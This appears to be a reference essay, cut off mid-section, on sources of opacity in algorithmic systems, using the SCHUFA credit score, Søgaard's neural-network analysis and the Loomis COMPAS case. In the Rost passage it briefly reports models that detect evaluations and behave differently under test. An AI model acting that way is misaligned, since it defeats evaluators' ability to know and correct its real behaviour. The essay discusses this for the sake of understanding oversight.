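# Telling opacity that can only be managed from opacity that can be removed

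## What opacity is and why its sources matter

In the study of computer models and the institutions that run them, opacity is a person's lack of knowledge of the facts about a process that they need to judge its results. It is popularly pictured as a black box, where a person sees what goes in and what comes out but not what happens in between. Whether a process is opaque depends on the person, the time, and the question being asked. A bank's lending model can be opaque to an applicant but clear to the analyst who built it, and that analyst may know how the model works in general without knowing why it gave a particular applicant a low score.

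Suppose a bank refuses a woman a loan and she asks why. She may not learn the reason because the bank knows it and will not say, because the bank gives her the whole model and she cannot read it, or because nobody, inside the bank or outside it, can say why the model scored her as it did. The three cases look much alike to her, but they need different remedies. A law requiring the bank to answer would help her only if the bank were withholding the reason. If she cannot read the model, she needs an adviser or an explanation in plain language. If nobody can explain the score, the bank would have to use a different kind of model, or someone would have to check its decisions without knowing the reasons for them.

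A real dispute of this kind reached the EU's Court of Justice in *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023). A German bank had refused OQ a loan because of a score from SCHUFA, a private credit agency. She asked SCHUFA what data it held on her and asked it to erase anything incorrect. According to Verfassungsblog (2023), SCHUFA told her that her score was 85.96. According to the law firm TLT, it also outlined its method in broad terms but withheld the specific data behind the calculation as a trade secret. Secrecy was therefore one source of the opacity, but OQ could not tell whether she would have been able to follow the full calculation if SCHUFA had disclosed it.

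In this setting, a *model* is a procedure that turns facts about a case, such as an applicant, into an output, such as a score. (Scientists use the word more widely, for any description that gives them access to some phenomenon.) The simplest kind is a table of points. The score that SCHUFA introduced in March 2026 works this way. By SCHUFA's own description, consumers earn points on twelve criteria, for a total between 100 and 999. Anyone with the table can compute the total, $s = p_1 + p_2 + \dots + p_{12}$, and see which criterion lowered their score most. A *readable model*, which most of the literature calls interpretable, is one simple enough that a person can follow how it reaches each output.

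In a neural network, by contrast, data enter at an input layer, pass through one or more hidden layers and leave at an output layer. The numbers on the connections between layers, called *weights*, determine the output. These weights are set through *training* rather than by hand. A developer feeds the network many past cases, such as loans that borrowers did or did not repay, and compares each output with what actually happened. A procedure then adjusts the weights slightly to reduce the error, and the process repeats many times. After training, the developer can print every weight, and a computer can use the weights and an applicant's data to reproduce her score exactly. Even then, it may be that no one can explain in words why the score is low.

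Most proposals for dealing with opacity build on a few measures. *Disclosure* means giving the public, an affected person, a court, a regulator or an auditor information that its holder had withheld. An *audit* is an examination of a system by someone independent of its maker and operator. A *post-hoc explanation* is an account of an output that a separate method produces afterwards, without reading the model itself. For example, a second program might vary the applicant's income, measure how the score changes, and report that income mattered a great deal. The most drastic measure is to replace an opaque model with a readable one, because this changes the system as well as what people know about it.

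### Opaque to whom, and for how long

Most later writers start from a definition in *The philosophical novelty of computer simulation methods* (Humphreys 2008; in print 2009), a philosophy of science paper about simulations in physics and chemistry. It defines a process as epistemically opaque to an agent X at a time t when X "does not know at t all of the epistemically relevant elements" of the process. An element is epistemically relevant, roughly, if it bears on whether someone is entitled to believe the result. If $R$ is the set of relevant elements and $K(X,t)$ is what X knows at t, the process is opaque to X at t whenever some member of $R$ is not in $K(X,t)$.

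Under this definition, a process is opaque to anyone who doesn't know even one of its relevant elements. Taken literally, that makes nearly everything opaque to nearly everyone, and Humphreys remarks in a footnote that readers can easily construct definitions of partial and full opacity. The definition also leaves open which elements count as relevant. His example is a mathematical proof, where one reader regards a step as part of the justification and another finds it too trivial to mention. Similarly, a loan applicant may want to know which fact to correct, while a regulator wants to know whether the model treats two groups of applicants alike. They need different facts about the same model, so it can be opaque to one of them and not to the other.

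Humphreys then adds a stronger notion. A process is *essentially* opaque to X if "it is impossible, given the nature of X," for X to know all the relevant elements, so waiting, studying or asking will not help. He has in mind computer simulations with so many steps, carried out so fast, that no person or group can in practice reproduce them. People did work through the earliest versions of some well-known simulations by hand, such as Thomas Schelling's model of residential segregation. Humphreys rejects the objection that a person with enough time could in principle do the same for any simulation. He considers this a philosophical fantasy, since the people who have to judge the results do not have that time.

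Greif's *Models, Algorithms, and the Subjects of Transparency* reads "given the nature of X" as a claim about real agents under real constraints, not about every logically possible situation, so the phrase claims less than it may seem to. Opacity is essential exactly to the extent that the agent has no realistic means of getting past those constraints, and the same process might be open to an agent with other abilities. Essential opacity also does not imply that any single element is out of reach. A person who could never check all the multiplications in a simulation can still check any one they pick, so spot checks remain possible even when full understanding is impossible.

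Essential opacity also takes the process as given. The philosophers Roman Frigg and Julian Reiss had suggested that new mathematics might one day solve exactly the equations that scientists now have to simulate. Humphreys agrees that in that event the opacity between model and application would disappear. People would be no cleverer by nature; they would have a different process to follow. For questions of policy this matters a good deal, because a bank or a regulator can often change the process. So two further terms are useful. *Removable* opacity ends when a law, a practice or a design is changed while the system still does its job. *Fundamental* opacity would survive every available change of rule, skill or design, and people can only reduce or manage it. A network with millions of weights may well be essentially opaque to a loan officer, and the opacity may still be removable if a table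 of points would serve the bank as well. (Writers disagree about how strictly to take "fundamental".)

Humphreys's definition fits machine learning imperfectly. In a simulation, scientists wrote the equations but cannot follow the volume of calculation, whereas nobody wrote the rule that connects a trained network's inputs to its outputs. His earlier book, *Extending Ourselves*, already allowed for both cases. According to a review in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, the book describes opacity as arising when a computation runs too fast for people to follow in detail, or when no explicit algorithm links inputs to outputs.

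Müller (2025) argues in *Deep opacity in AI* that someone who asks why a bank rejected her credit card application wants a justification and not merely a cause. He prefers a revised definition by Juan Durán and Nico Formanek, under which a process is opaque to X when X cannot access and survey all the steps of its *justification*. Under this definition, a complete list of weights might leave the process just as opaque to the applicant, since a weight is part of the cause of her score and not, on its face, a reason for it.

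### Two ways of sorting opacity

The best-known list of sources is the sociologist Jenna Burrell's. Burrell (2016), in *How the machine thinks*, looked at systems that classify and rank people and things, among them spam filters, search engines, fraud detection and credit scoring, and separated three forms of opacity:

- intentional secrecy on the part of a company or a state;
- technical illiteracy, where the person lacks the skill to read what is in front of them;
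- opacity that arises from the way machine learning works and from the scale at which people apply it.

These are the three reasons in the loan example. John Danaher's essay *What's happening inside the black box?* (2016), on the blog Philosophical Disquisitions, considers what could be done about each. Companies and governments keep their methods secret, he writes, either to protect a valuable product from competitors or to stop people from gaming the system. Since people created this secrecy deliberately, people can end it, though powerful interests will resist. He suggests a compromise in which auditors examine systems on the public's behalf. Illiteracy has no such rationale, and the remedies are schooling, public outreach and journalists who can translate technical material. He thinks neither legal reform nor education would help much with the opacity of machine learning. The remaining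 option is to redesign the system to work without the opaque mechanism, which he expects to be hard once such systems are in place.

Burrell's middle category, illiteracy, covers more than its name suggests. *Practical Judgment, Virtue, and Intuition in the Use of Opaque AI-Enabled Systems* (2026), which is mainly about soldiers, adopts her idea that a system can be understandable in principle but opaque in practice to a given user, and adds that illiteracy is only one of the human limits that can cause this. A debt adviser who reads code fluently may still find a system opaque if she has only ten minutes per client. *Data over dialogue* (2025), on medical AI, gives a stronger reading of Burrell's third category, describing it as a cognitive mismatch in which the system's reasoning cannot be explained in terms humans can understand at all. Someone can accept that a model is big and hard to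 follow without accepting this much stronger claim.

Müller distinguishes three kinds of opacity by who does not or cannot know what a system does. Opacity is *shallow* when the people affected do not know what the system does but the institution that runs it could find out. It is *standard*, or black-box, opacity when the expert analysts do not know either. It is *deep* when the analysts cannot possibly know what the system might do. His main example of deep opacity is what information some future method might extract from a set of personal data.

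| Why the applicant cannot find out | Burrell's form | Müller's kind | Who lacks the knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|
| The bank knows and will not say | Intentional secrecy | Shallow | The applicant |
| She cannot read the model | Technical illiteracy | Shallow, if the bank could explain it | Anyone without the skill |
| Nobody can say why the model scored her so | Working and scale of machine learning | Standard | Applicant, bank and developers |
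| Nobody can say what later analysis may draw from her data | None | Deep | Everyone |

The two schemes agree most clearly on secrecy and machine learning. Both separate cases where somebody has the answer and withholds it from cases where even the experts have no answer. They differ on illiteracy, which Müller does not treat as a separate category, and on deep opacity, which concerns what data may reveal rather than why a model gave a certain score. Burrell's general description of opacity is that the person who receives a decision has no concrete sense of how it came about. Müller objects that this covers only the shallow case. The objection is fair as a criticism of her opening description, but it does not apply to her threefold division, whose last form also covers experts.

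Burrell's scheme is the more useful of the two schemes for choosing a remedy because it sorts opacity by cause. Knowing only that the bank understands a decision and the applicant does not is too little to decide whether to change the law or write a clearer letter. But neither scheme settles which opacity can be removed, and a label such as "standard" or "machine learning" is not enough to tell. Müller first ties standard opacity to what experts can know even after research, then presents it as something an expert analyst can overcome, and in his conclusion concedes that avoiding it would take massive changes in practice but is not impossible.

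### From sources to remedies

The reason for separating the sources at all is an argument about remedies. In its simplest form it goes:

1. Opacity has several sources, and a single system can have more than one of them at once.
2. Some of these sources would end under a different rule, practice or design.
3. Some would not end under any change that is available.
4. A remedy aimed at the wrong source fails: it costs money or effort and leaves the person as ignorant as before.
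5. So anyone who wants to choose a remedy must first find the source.

Herrera and Calderón (2025), in *Opacity as a Feature, Not a Flaw*, defend something close to premises 2 to 4. They call opacity "accidental" when it comes from avoidable conditions such as a poor interface, missing documentation or institutional secrecy, and "per se" when it is inherent in the model's complexity and remains even for expert users. They argue that institutions should reduce accidental opacity and manage per se opacity through oversight, explanations fitted to each person's role, and a right to challenge the outcome. The paper illustrates its framework with imagined cases, so it shows how the premises fit together more than it shows that they are true.

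SCHUFA, the company that OQ had trouble with, provides at least one good real example for premise 2. Its earlier scoring, which critics had long called opaque, used 250 criteria, according to IamExpat's *What are the new changes to Germany's SCHUFA credit score system?* When the new twelve-criteria score launched, Fiedler (2026) reported in *Neuer SCHUFA-Score* that consumers can work it out for themselves. SCHUFA had chosen to use the other 238 criteria, but opacity counts as removable only if the system still does its job without it, so it also matters whether the shorter list predicts repayment as well as the longer one did.

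SCHUFA calls the result the world's first completely transparent credit score. But the German consumer federation vzbv (2026) collected complaints from people whose rating had dropped from "very good" or "excellent" to "good" or lower under the new system although, they said, nothing in their finances had changed. One of them called the drop neither transparent nor justified. Some may not have read the table, but it shows only how today's points add up. The redesign made the current score's calculation clear but left it unclear why these people's ratings had fallen, because a full explanation requires the old model as well as the new one.

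*From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (Rost, 2026) offers some support for premise 4. Rost applies Burrell's idea that different forms of opacity need different remedies to the bodies that oversee AI, and judges whether disclosure would be enough for each of six forms. Only commercial secrecy gets a plain yes. The example is COMPAS, a statistical tool that American courts use to estimate whether a defendant will reoffend, which any trained reviewer could assess if its owner released the details. Two forms get "partially". One is volume, since the US Food and Drug Administration has authorised more than 1,250 medical devices that use AI, and its staff could review any one of them but would struggle to review them all. Three forms get a no. One of these involves models that detect a test and behave differently during it, so an evaluator who holds all the weights and training records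 may still not know what the model will do in use. These are one analyst's judgments on six cases, offered as hypotheses, but COMPAS and the test-detecting model differ so much that it is hard to see how one remedy could work for both.

EU law will soon provide a test closer to the loan example. Under the new consumer credit directive, reproduced by Lawplayer, borrowers can demand a "clear and comprehensible explanation" when a lender uses automated means to assess their creditworthiness. The directive applies from 20 November 2026, according to EU Monitor's *Directive 2023/2225* (2023). This right is well suited to cases where a bank withholds its reasons, and the requirement that the explanation be "clear and comprehensible" is meant to help borrowers who could not read the model. But if nobody can explain the model, the right cannot by itself produce an explanation. The lender would have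 to change the model, or offer a post-hoc explanation and hope that it is accurate.

The advice to find the source of opacity first is hard to follow when secrecy hides the other sources. As long as SCHUFA kept its calculation secret, no outsider could establish whether it was also hard to read. Some disclosure therefore has to come before the diagnosis, but it need not be public. An auditor who sees the model in confidence can report whether a trained person could follow it, without revealing the trade secret to anyone else. Where a remedy takes little effort, such as a clearer refusal letter, a bank may as well try it before finding the source. Finding the source first matters when the remedy has serious drawbacks, as when a legislature overrides trade secrets or a hospital gives up a more accurate model for a readable one.

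People dispute premise 3 the most, but the conclusion does not need it. Even if every source of opacity were removable, secrecy and illiteracy would still call for different remedies, and one should still find out which is at work. Premise 3 determines whether it ever makes sense to stop trying to remove opacity and spend the money on managing it instead. An institution that wrongly believes its opacity is fundamental will give up on a remedy that exists, and it may find the belief convenient. If it wrongly believes the opacity is removable, it will keep paying for explanations that do not improve anyone's understanding.

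## How to tell a limit from a choice

When a bank tells a regulator that nobody can explain its lending model, it might mean that its current staff can't explain it, that no possible being could, or that the bank would have to accept a worse model to make it explainable. Only some of these would justify giving up on a remedy.

### Four meanings of "cannot be removed"

The weakest claim is that *this reader cannot understand the process now*. COBOL, a programming language from the 1950s, is still common in business software, but most curricula dropped it decades ago. *Sources of Opacity in Computer Systems* (Mann, Crook and colleagues, 2023) points out that the last generation of COBOL programmers is retiring and that companies now lack people who can maintain the old code. A bank with a COBOL program may employ nobody who can understand it, but it could change that by hiring someone who can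 or training an employee.

The claim that *no human could understand the process* is stronger. In *Transparency in Complex Computational Systems*, Creel gives the example of a computer-aided mathematical proof with thousands of cases. Someone could print out every case, but checking a long enough program line by line would take more than a lifetime. A person who checked one multiplication per second for eight hours every day would take about five weeks to check a million and about 95 years to check a billion.

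A still stronger claim is that *no agent could understand it, however able*. This can be true when the information no longer exists. Søgaard, in *On the Opacity of Deep Neural Networks*, imagines two identical neural networks. One reached its weights through training. The other started with exactly those weights by sheer chance, before seeing any data. Since the networks are the same, not even a superhuman intelligence could tell from the weights alone which one had been trained. Mathematics may supply other examples, such as the proof that no general procedure can determine, for every program and input, whether the program will ever stop.

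Finally, someone may mean that *the opacity cannot be removed without giving up what the system is for*. Detectors at the Large Hadron Collider register about 600 million particle collisions a second, and the physicists keep about 100 of them. Creel describes a group there that was considering deep learning for the sorting because it was faster, although nobody would be able to reconstruct why the network kept one collision and discarded another. A procedure the physicists understood better would be no use to them if it couldn't keep up with the detectors. A bank's fraud filter can have the same problem even though plenty of people could understand its rules, because fraudsters would work around the rules once the bank published them.

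Opacity that no agent can overcome in one model may still be removable in future models, so these four claims don't form a single scale with fundamental opacity at the top. If a developer deletes the training records, for example, no agent, however able, can recover the history from the weights, but the developer can keep the records next time. Similarly, a program too long for any human to check is no great problem if a short one would do the same work. Whether opacity is removable usually depends on the claim about purpose, and that claim needs evidence about how much speed, accuracy or security the alternative would lose.

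A post on the academic blog Crooked Timber (2026) suggests that opacity could be modelled roughly as a trade-off between the quality of an output and the cost of monitoring the process behind it, though it allows that some opacity might instead be "ontological", or part of the nature of the process. Where there is a trade-off, "we cannot explain it" means that an explanation would require more expensive monitoring or a worse output, and a regulator can ask how much more expensive or how much worse.

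### Whether some opacity has nothing to do with the knower

Most accounts of opacity mention some shortcoming in the person who faces it, such as a lack of technical skill or the slowness of the human mind. In *Explaining Epistemic Opacity*, Alvarado (2021) argues that such shortcomings cannot explain some of the opacity in simulations and machine learning, because it does not arise from the agent's limits or respond to changes in them. He calls this opacity agent-neutral or agent-independent.

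At first sight this contradicts Humphreys's definition, which makes a process opaque *to an agent X* at a time t. But the definition can be true of every agent at once. If $R$ is again the set of relevant elements and $K(X,t)$ is what X knows at t, then a process is opaque to everyone when

$$\text{for every } X:\quad R \not\subseteq K(X,t).$$

This formula still mentions a knower, but it defines opacity without attributing it to the knower or to any other cause. Alvarado's claim is about causes, so he could accept the definition and still be right.

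The conflict is with Humphreys's stronger notion, essential opacity, where knowing all the relevant elements is impossible "given the nature of X". The nature of X does not explain why a history is opaque when its training records have been deleted. Perfect memory and unlimited time would not let X recover the records, while a person of ordinary abilities who had kept a log would know the history. This case fits Alvarado's description well. The billion multiplications do not fit it, because a faster mind could get through them. They are opaque to every human because humans share a limit.

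Some cases are harder to classify. A program with 300 independent yes-or-no branches has $2^{300}$ possible paths, or about $2 \times 10^{90}$, too many for any machine we could build to run. But a sufficiently clever mathematician might prove something about all the paths without running any of them, so whether this opacity is independent of the agent seems to depend on how clever an agent we are willing to imagine. Beisbart (2021) takes a middle position, on which opacity is a method's disposition to resist knowledge and understanding, and its degree depends on how hard the method is for humans.

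Alvarado argues that educating the reader sometimes cannot work, which is useful to know when choosing a remedy. In a related criticism, Mann and colleagues say that Humphreys's definition does not capture the fact that overcoming an agent's limits is not always the best way to deal with opacity. However, agent-independent opacity is not always fundamental, as the example of the missing log shows.

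### Asking the builders

The easiest test is to ask the system's builders the question. If they can answer it and outsiders can't, the opacity comes from either secrecy or the outsiders' lack of skill. Giving outsiders the builders' material will show which, because they will then understand if secrecy was the only obstacle. If the builders can't answer either, disclosure alone won't help, because they have no answer to disclose.

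The test often gives different results for hand-written software and learned models. Somebody wrote each line of an ordinary program for a purpose, which an expert who knows the business well enough can usually work out. The weights of a trained network are obscure even to the data scientists who trained it, so an outside analyst with the same files is not much worse off than they are. The insiders do know more about how they collected the data, which type of model they chose and how they configured it, and which facts about each case they fed in. An order to disclose all this could still teach outsiders a good deal, even if nobody can interpret the weights. Outsiders would also need computing power and time to experiment, or the insiders will keep an advantage.

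Crooked Timber's *On Humphreys opacity reverse engineering and social externalities of LLMs* (2026) says that neither users nor engineers can survey in real time the steps that lead to the output of a large language model, the kind of system behind chatbots, and that it is not obvious they always could afterwards. It adds that asking the chatbot doesn't help, because it has no clear view of its own machinery either. The doubt about reconstructing the steps afterwards matters more than the inability to follow them in real time. As Creel objects to Humphreys, even the simplest calculation on a modern computer runs too fast to follow, but people can understand it a moment later from the code and the logs.

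A "no" from the builders also needs checking. They may not know only because nobody has looked. Creel describes scientists on the Dark Energy Survey, a cosmology project, who implemented the same model in two standard software packages and compared the results. They found coding errors that nobody in the field had known about. An honest insider could not have pointed to these errors beforehand, yet the opacity was removable by ordinary means. Knowledge may also be spread across a team, so that answering takes several engineers together. Some builders also have reasons to plead ignorance. Mann and colleagues list escaping regulation and hiding unlawful behaviour among the motives for opacity.

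Mann and colleagues suggest a similar order of questions. The first is whether someone is deliberately concealing the system, and the second is whether it is opaque to the relevant experts. If the experts understand it, the likely source of the opacity is a lack of skill, knowledge or tools among laypeople. If they don't, only the sources that affect experts remain. Mann and colleagues want practitioners to refine and validate this proposal, so there is no record yet of how often it leads to the right diagnosis.

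### Changing the reader

A second test is whether a specialist, a team, or the same reader with more time and better tools can answer the same question about the same system. If any of them can, the opacity came from whatever the original reader lacked.

The knowledge needed to remove opacity may be quite narrow. Creel describes a programmer who uses a ready-made integration function in Python. The function accepts her data and returns a number without an error message, but it isn't performing the calculation she expects. She could reread her own code for a long time without finding the fault, while someone who had studied the function's documentation might find it at once.

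Keeping the question fixed is harder than it sounds. Facchini and Termine's *Towards a Taxonomy for the Opacity of AI Systems* describes a molecular biologist who wants to understand how mutations lead to a disease. She may find a decision tree, which is usually considered easy to understand, just as opaque as a neural network, because neither shows the mechanism. Neuroscientists who study human vision regard neural networks as more transparent than systems of explicit rules, because the networks show how something organised a little like a brain could produce sight. These readers differ from the usual computer scientist in what they want to know as well as in what they can follow, so teaching the biologist more about decision trees would not give her the explanation she wants.

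If many readers fail, that is some evidence that no human could succeed, but the next reader may have a better tool. A calculation such as the 95 years above is stronger evidence because it applies to everybody, but it only covers checking the steps. Creel argues that a person who had checked every step might still not see how the steps together produce the result. For example, someone with the weights of a smaller neural network can trace an image through the layers and predict how the network will classify it. They will not learn from the trace how much each artificial neuron contributed or why another network would classify the image differently, and more time would not necessarily help.

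### Adding one property at a time

If neither the builders nor any other reader can explain a model, the cause is presumably something about the model itself, and Søgaard proposes a way to find out what. He distinguishes two kinds of opacity in neural networks. *Prediction opacity*, which he calls inference-opacity, means that experts who inspect the model cannot say why, in general, it gives a certain output for a certain input. *Learning opacity*, which he calls training-opacity, means that they cannot say how the training data led to the weights. A doctor can justify a cancer diagnosis in two similar ways, by pointing to a patch on an X-ray or by saying that past patients with the same symptoms had cancer.

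To test whether a property causes opacity, Søgaard adds it to a small model that people can read and sees whether the model becomes opaque. He explains that the reverse test, removing the property from an opaque model to see whether it becomes clear, can fail when opacity has more than one source. If a book is hard to read because of both its topic and its long sentences, shortening the sentences will not make it easy, even though their length was part of the problem. For the same reason, someone who pays for a remedy may remove a genuine source of opacity and find the system no more transparent than it was.

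He starts from two readable models. One is a decision tree, a set of nested if-then rules that an algorithm derives from data. It takes an object's colour and shape and outputs 1 for red cylinders and blue boxes, and 0 for red boxes and blue cylinders.

The other is a Naive Bayes classifier, which estimates how common each feature is in each class and treats the features as independent. In Søgaard's example it looks only at shape. Both classes are equally likely at the start, with a probability of 0.5. In class 1, 90% of objects are boxes and 10% are cylinders. In class 0 each shape accounts for half. (The paper prints 0.1 for cylinders in class 0, but this must be a slip, since the two shares have to add up to 1.) For a box, the comparison is

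$$0.5 \times 0.9 = 0.45 \ \text{ for class 1,} \qquad 0.5 \times 0.5 = 0.25 \ \text{ for class 0,}$$

so the model answers 1. For a cylinder the figures are 0.05 and 0.25, and it answers 0. The learning is just as easy to follow. If 90 of the 100 training examples in class 1 were boxes, the model's figure is 0.9, in whatever order the examples arrived.

Søgaard then considers five properties that people have blamed for the opacity of neural networks. His verdicts on whether each is enough by itself to make a model opaque are as follows:

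| Property | What it means | Enough for prediction opacity? | Enough for learning opacity? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Size | The model has very many weights | Yes | No |
| Continuity | It works with values on a continuous scale | No | No |
| Nonlinearity | Its outputs are not simple weighted sums | No | No |
| Instrumentality | Its weights have no defined meaning | No | No |
| Incrementality | It learns from small batches of data, one after another | No | Yes, if the order affects the result |

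Size can make a model's decisions hard to follow. Few people could follow a decision tree with a million nested questions. The problem is less obvious with Naive Bayes, because one can read its figures one at a time, but Søgaard illustrates it with film reviews. A positive review of 50 words might contain four positive words and two negative ones, and one of 100 words might contain eight and four. "These eight outweigh those four" is a passable explanation, but longer reviews eventually contain too many relevant words for anyone to hold in mind, and a short list can't always replace them. People can still follow how the model learns, however many figures it contains, because each figure is a simple statistic that someone can compute from the data.

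People can read the small Naive Bayes model even though it works with continuous probabilities, so rounding a network's weights to a few whole values will not make the network readable.

*Nonlinearity.* The colour-and-shape tree is nonlinear but easy to follow. A linear model would give each colour and each shape a fixed number of points and compare the total with a threshold. No such model can reproduce the tree, because a red cylinder and a blue box together have the same four features as a red box and a blue cylinder. The two pairs therefore have the same combined total, so it is impossible for both objects in one pair to be above the threshold and both in the other to be below it. Søgaard also chains together two functions of a kind common in neural networks, each of which changes its rule at a threshold, as an income tax does. The result returns $x$ up to 15, $4x+3$ from there to 30,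 and $12x+19$ above 30. This takes a minute to work out but is not mysterious. A long chain of such functions would be mysterious, which Søgaard attributes to its size.

Some philosophers think networks are opaque because the units in their hidden layers do not stand for anything in particular, a property called instrumentality. Søgaard compares these units to compound quantities in science, such as mass, which is volume times density. Using mass in a decision tree would not make the tree opaque.

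I find this his least convincing verdict, but the objection can be stated in general terms, without relying on anyone's taste.

People already had a concept of mass, but Mann and colleagues note that some AI systems seem to respond to subtle patterns that are meaningless to humans. A lending model could, for example, have a single rule that refuses a loan whenever some odd combination of postcode, age and shoe size exceeds 0.37. Anyone could follow the rule, so the model would be transparent by Søgaard's definition, but the rule would not give an applicant a justification in Müller's sense.

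*Incrementality.* Søgaard points to the perceptron, a single-layer neural network whose final weights can depend on the order of the training data. Suppose two past borrowers, described by the numbers (2, 1) and (1, 2), both repaid their loans. The model starts with weights (0, 0) and predicts repayment when the weighted sum is above zero. Whenever the model fails to predict a repayment, training adds that borrower's numbers to the weights. If (2, 1) comes first, the weights become (2, 1) and then stay the same, because they correctly predict repayment for the other borrower: $2 \times 1 + 1 \times 2 = 4$. If (1, 2) comes first, the weights end up as (1, 2). A new applicant with the numbers (1, −1) scores 1 under the weights (2, 1) and −1 under the weights (1, 2), so whether she gets the loan depends on which borrower came first in the training data.

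Someone who has only the final weights and unordered data cannot reconstruct this, even for a model with two weights. The exception in the table covers algorithms such as ID5R, which builds a decision tree incrementally but provably produces the same tree whatever the order of the data. For other algorithms, Søgaard's remedy is to keep a complete training history. This supplies the missing information but leaves the reader with a problem of size. Søgaard admits that the history would be hard to make sense of. By his count, a network with $n$ weights and $m$ batches of data involves at least $m \times n^2$ interactions, or $10^{18}$ if both numbers are a million.

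One weakness of the test is that it is a thought experiment. Søgaard himself judges whether each altered model is still readable, without testing it on people. The test could also miss opacity that arises only from a combination of properties, because it adds them one at a time. Søgaard answers that he has found no small model in the literature that is prediction-opaque, and he offers the "bold empirical hypothesis" that there are none. He adds that people tend to call some algorithms transparent even though they are large, instrumental and incremental at once, such as online random forests (collections of decision trees that learn step by step). This seems to conflict with his own view that size causes opacity, since a large random forest ought to be opaque. He also concedes that he has no proof that size is the only source, although his conclusion states without qualification that prediction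 opacity stems from size.

Even if Søgaard is right about size, the opacity may not be removable. He reports that developers can sometimes prune 19 out of every 20 weights with little loss of performance, but a network with a million weights would still have 50,000 left. He says high performance often requires a large model, though a much smaller one can often summarise the large one's behaviour. Developers have to settle case by case whether a smaller model would do the job. Søgaard adds that opacity matters in practice only if there is a transparent alternative, and the alternative is often a person. A doctor whose past sleep apnea patients all happened to have bushy eyebrows may start using eyebrows to diagnose the condition without realising it, and nobody can inspect her reasoning to check.

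### Finer lists of sources

Burrell's three forms are enough for a first diagnosis, but several later lists pick out sources that hers would hide or lump together.

Creel sets aside opacity caused by secrecy or illiteracy and distinguishes three kinds of transparency that even skilled people can lack. *Functional* transparency is knowing which algorithm, or abstract procedure, a program carries out. *Structural* transparency is knowing how the code carries it out. *Run* transparency is knowing what happened on a particular occasion, with particular hardware and data. Any of them can be present without the others. Climate models, for instance, accumulate makeshift fixes that keep them working but have no basis in theory, so a model may appear to follow a tidy algorithm that the fixes have altered.

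Run transparency is the most useful addition to Burrell's list. When scientists fly telescopes on balloons, cosmic rays can flip bits in the equipment and corrupt the data. An expert could understand the algorithm and every line of code and still not find the error, because it isn't in either. The scientists need records of the run itself, along with hardware that detects and repairs such flips. Similarly, a bank that gave an applicant a strange score might have a sound model and one corrupted record.

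Facchini and Termine consider both Burrell's list and Creel's too coarse because both concentrate on the inner workings of the system. Their *access* opacity covers roughly what Burrell's three forms do, but they apply it separately to the training data, the learning procedure and the finished model. *Semantic* opacity occurs when people cannot attach a meaning to what the model has learned or to the steps by which it draws conclusions. *Link* opacity occurs when people can learn too little from a model about the thing it represents. A points table for loans would not be opaque on Burrell's list, but a reader who sees that frequent moves take 40 points off an applicant's score may still not know why people who move often should be worse at repaying.

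Mann and colleagues don't count link opacity as a separate source, because they think it results from complexity combined with representations foreign to humans. The biologist's decision tree is a good reason to doubt this. Even if the tree were small and every question in it used familiar terms, she would still learn nothing from it about how the mutations cause the disease.

Their own list is the most practical of the three. It has eight sources in three groups:

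- architectural: complexity, and representations foreign to humans;
- analytical: missing skills and background knowledge, missing tools, and a lack of resources such as time, money or computing power;
- socio-technical: dependence on other people's expertise, lost knowledge, and intentional concealment.

They say that earlier overviews had overlooked missing tools, a lack of resources and lost knowledge. These are easy to mistake for more permanent causes of opacity, because an expert who lacks the right tool looks, from outside, much like an expert facing a system that nobody could ever understand. A reader using Burrell's list might attribute both cases to machine learning. The COBOL program involves no machine learning or secrecy, and its owner could reverse engineer it to recover the lost knowledge, or replace it.

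The categories overlap, as Mann and colleagues acknowledge. A makeshift fix in old code can count as complexity, as dependence on the colleague who wrote it, and as lost knowledge once she has left. They also acknowledge that some of their remedies may have limits. More resources will not help with an intractable computation, and people may have to accept depending on other experts, because nobody has time to learn everything their colleagues know.

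## Opacity caused by secrecy

Opacity is caused by secrecy when the holder of information withholds it and someone outside could understand it. Disclosure then ends the opacity and usually leaves the system working as before, so the argument is mostly about who should see the information and what its holder would lose.

### A risk score that nobody in court could check

The standard case is the Wisconsin Supreme Court's *State of Wisconsin v. Eric L. Loomis* (2016). Prosecutors believed that Loomis had driven the car in a drive-by shooting. He denied it and pleaded guilty to two lesser charges, fleeing a traffic officer and driving a vehicle without its owner's consent. The report the judge received before sentencing included a COMPAS assessment. The company Northpointe designed COMPAS to help corrections staff decide how to place, supervise and treat offenders. It compares facts from a person's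 criminal file and an interview with data on a similar group, and produces scores from one to ten for pretrial risk, the general risk of reoffending and the risk of violent reoffending. Loomis scored high on all three. The judge cited the scores among his reasons for ruling out probation, and imposed consecutive sentences of four and seven years, with six of the eleven years in confinement.

Loomis could see his scores and the answers recorded for 21 questions, including that he had been arrested 12 times before. He could not see how COMPAS turned the answers into scores, because Northpointe treated that as a trade secret. The two sides could not even agree on how COMPAS used his sex. Loomis thought being male counted against him, while the state said COMPAS only compared him with other men. His expert witness testified that the judge did not know whether the comparison group came from Wisconsin,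 New York or California.

Loomis argued that he had a right to a sentence based on accurate information, and that he could not test the accuracy of a secret calculation. The Wisconsin Supreme Court replied that he could check the 21 answers and use other evidence to argue that the scores were wrong. That would help only with mistakes in the input. If the file had wrongly listed 12 arrests, Loomis could have said so, but he could not find out whether COMPAS gave arrests too much weight. The court also found his case different from earlier ones in which judges had relied on reports that defendants never saw, because the judge and Loomis had the same document. But this shows only that the judge knew as little about the calculation as Loomis did. Justice Shirley Abrahamson wrote separately that the court had repeatedly asked both sides how COMPAS worked and got few answers. She said her colleagues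 had made a mistake in refusing Northpointe's request to submit a brief about the tool.

The court upheld the sentence, partly because the trial judge said he would have imposed the same one without COMPAS. It did not order Northpointe to disclose anything. Instead it restricted what judges may do with the scores. They may not use them to decide whether to imprison someone or for how long, or as the deciding factor in whether an offender can safely live under supervision in the community, and they must give independent reasons for the sentence. Any presentence report containing a COMPAS assessment must also carry written warnings:

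- Northpointe has invoked trade secrecy to avoid disclosing how it weighs the factors and determines the scores.
- The scores rest on group data and cannot identify a particular high-risk individual.
- Some studies have asked whether COMPAS disproportionately rates minority offenders as high-risk.
- Nobody has yet validated the tool on Wisconsin's population.
- Its makers intended it for corrections staff, not for sentencing.

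The court managed an opacity that someone could have removed. Rost judged that disclosure would have been enough, and a study that Abrahamson cites found that a model using only four facts about a prisoner performed as well as COMPAS. A judge can learn from the warnings that something is missing, but not how far to discount a score of eight. Northpointe was not a party to the case, which made an order against it awkward, but Wisconsin's Department of Corrections chose COMPAS in 2012 and could have made access for defence experts a condition of buying it.

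### Who decides whether a secret stays secret

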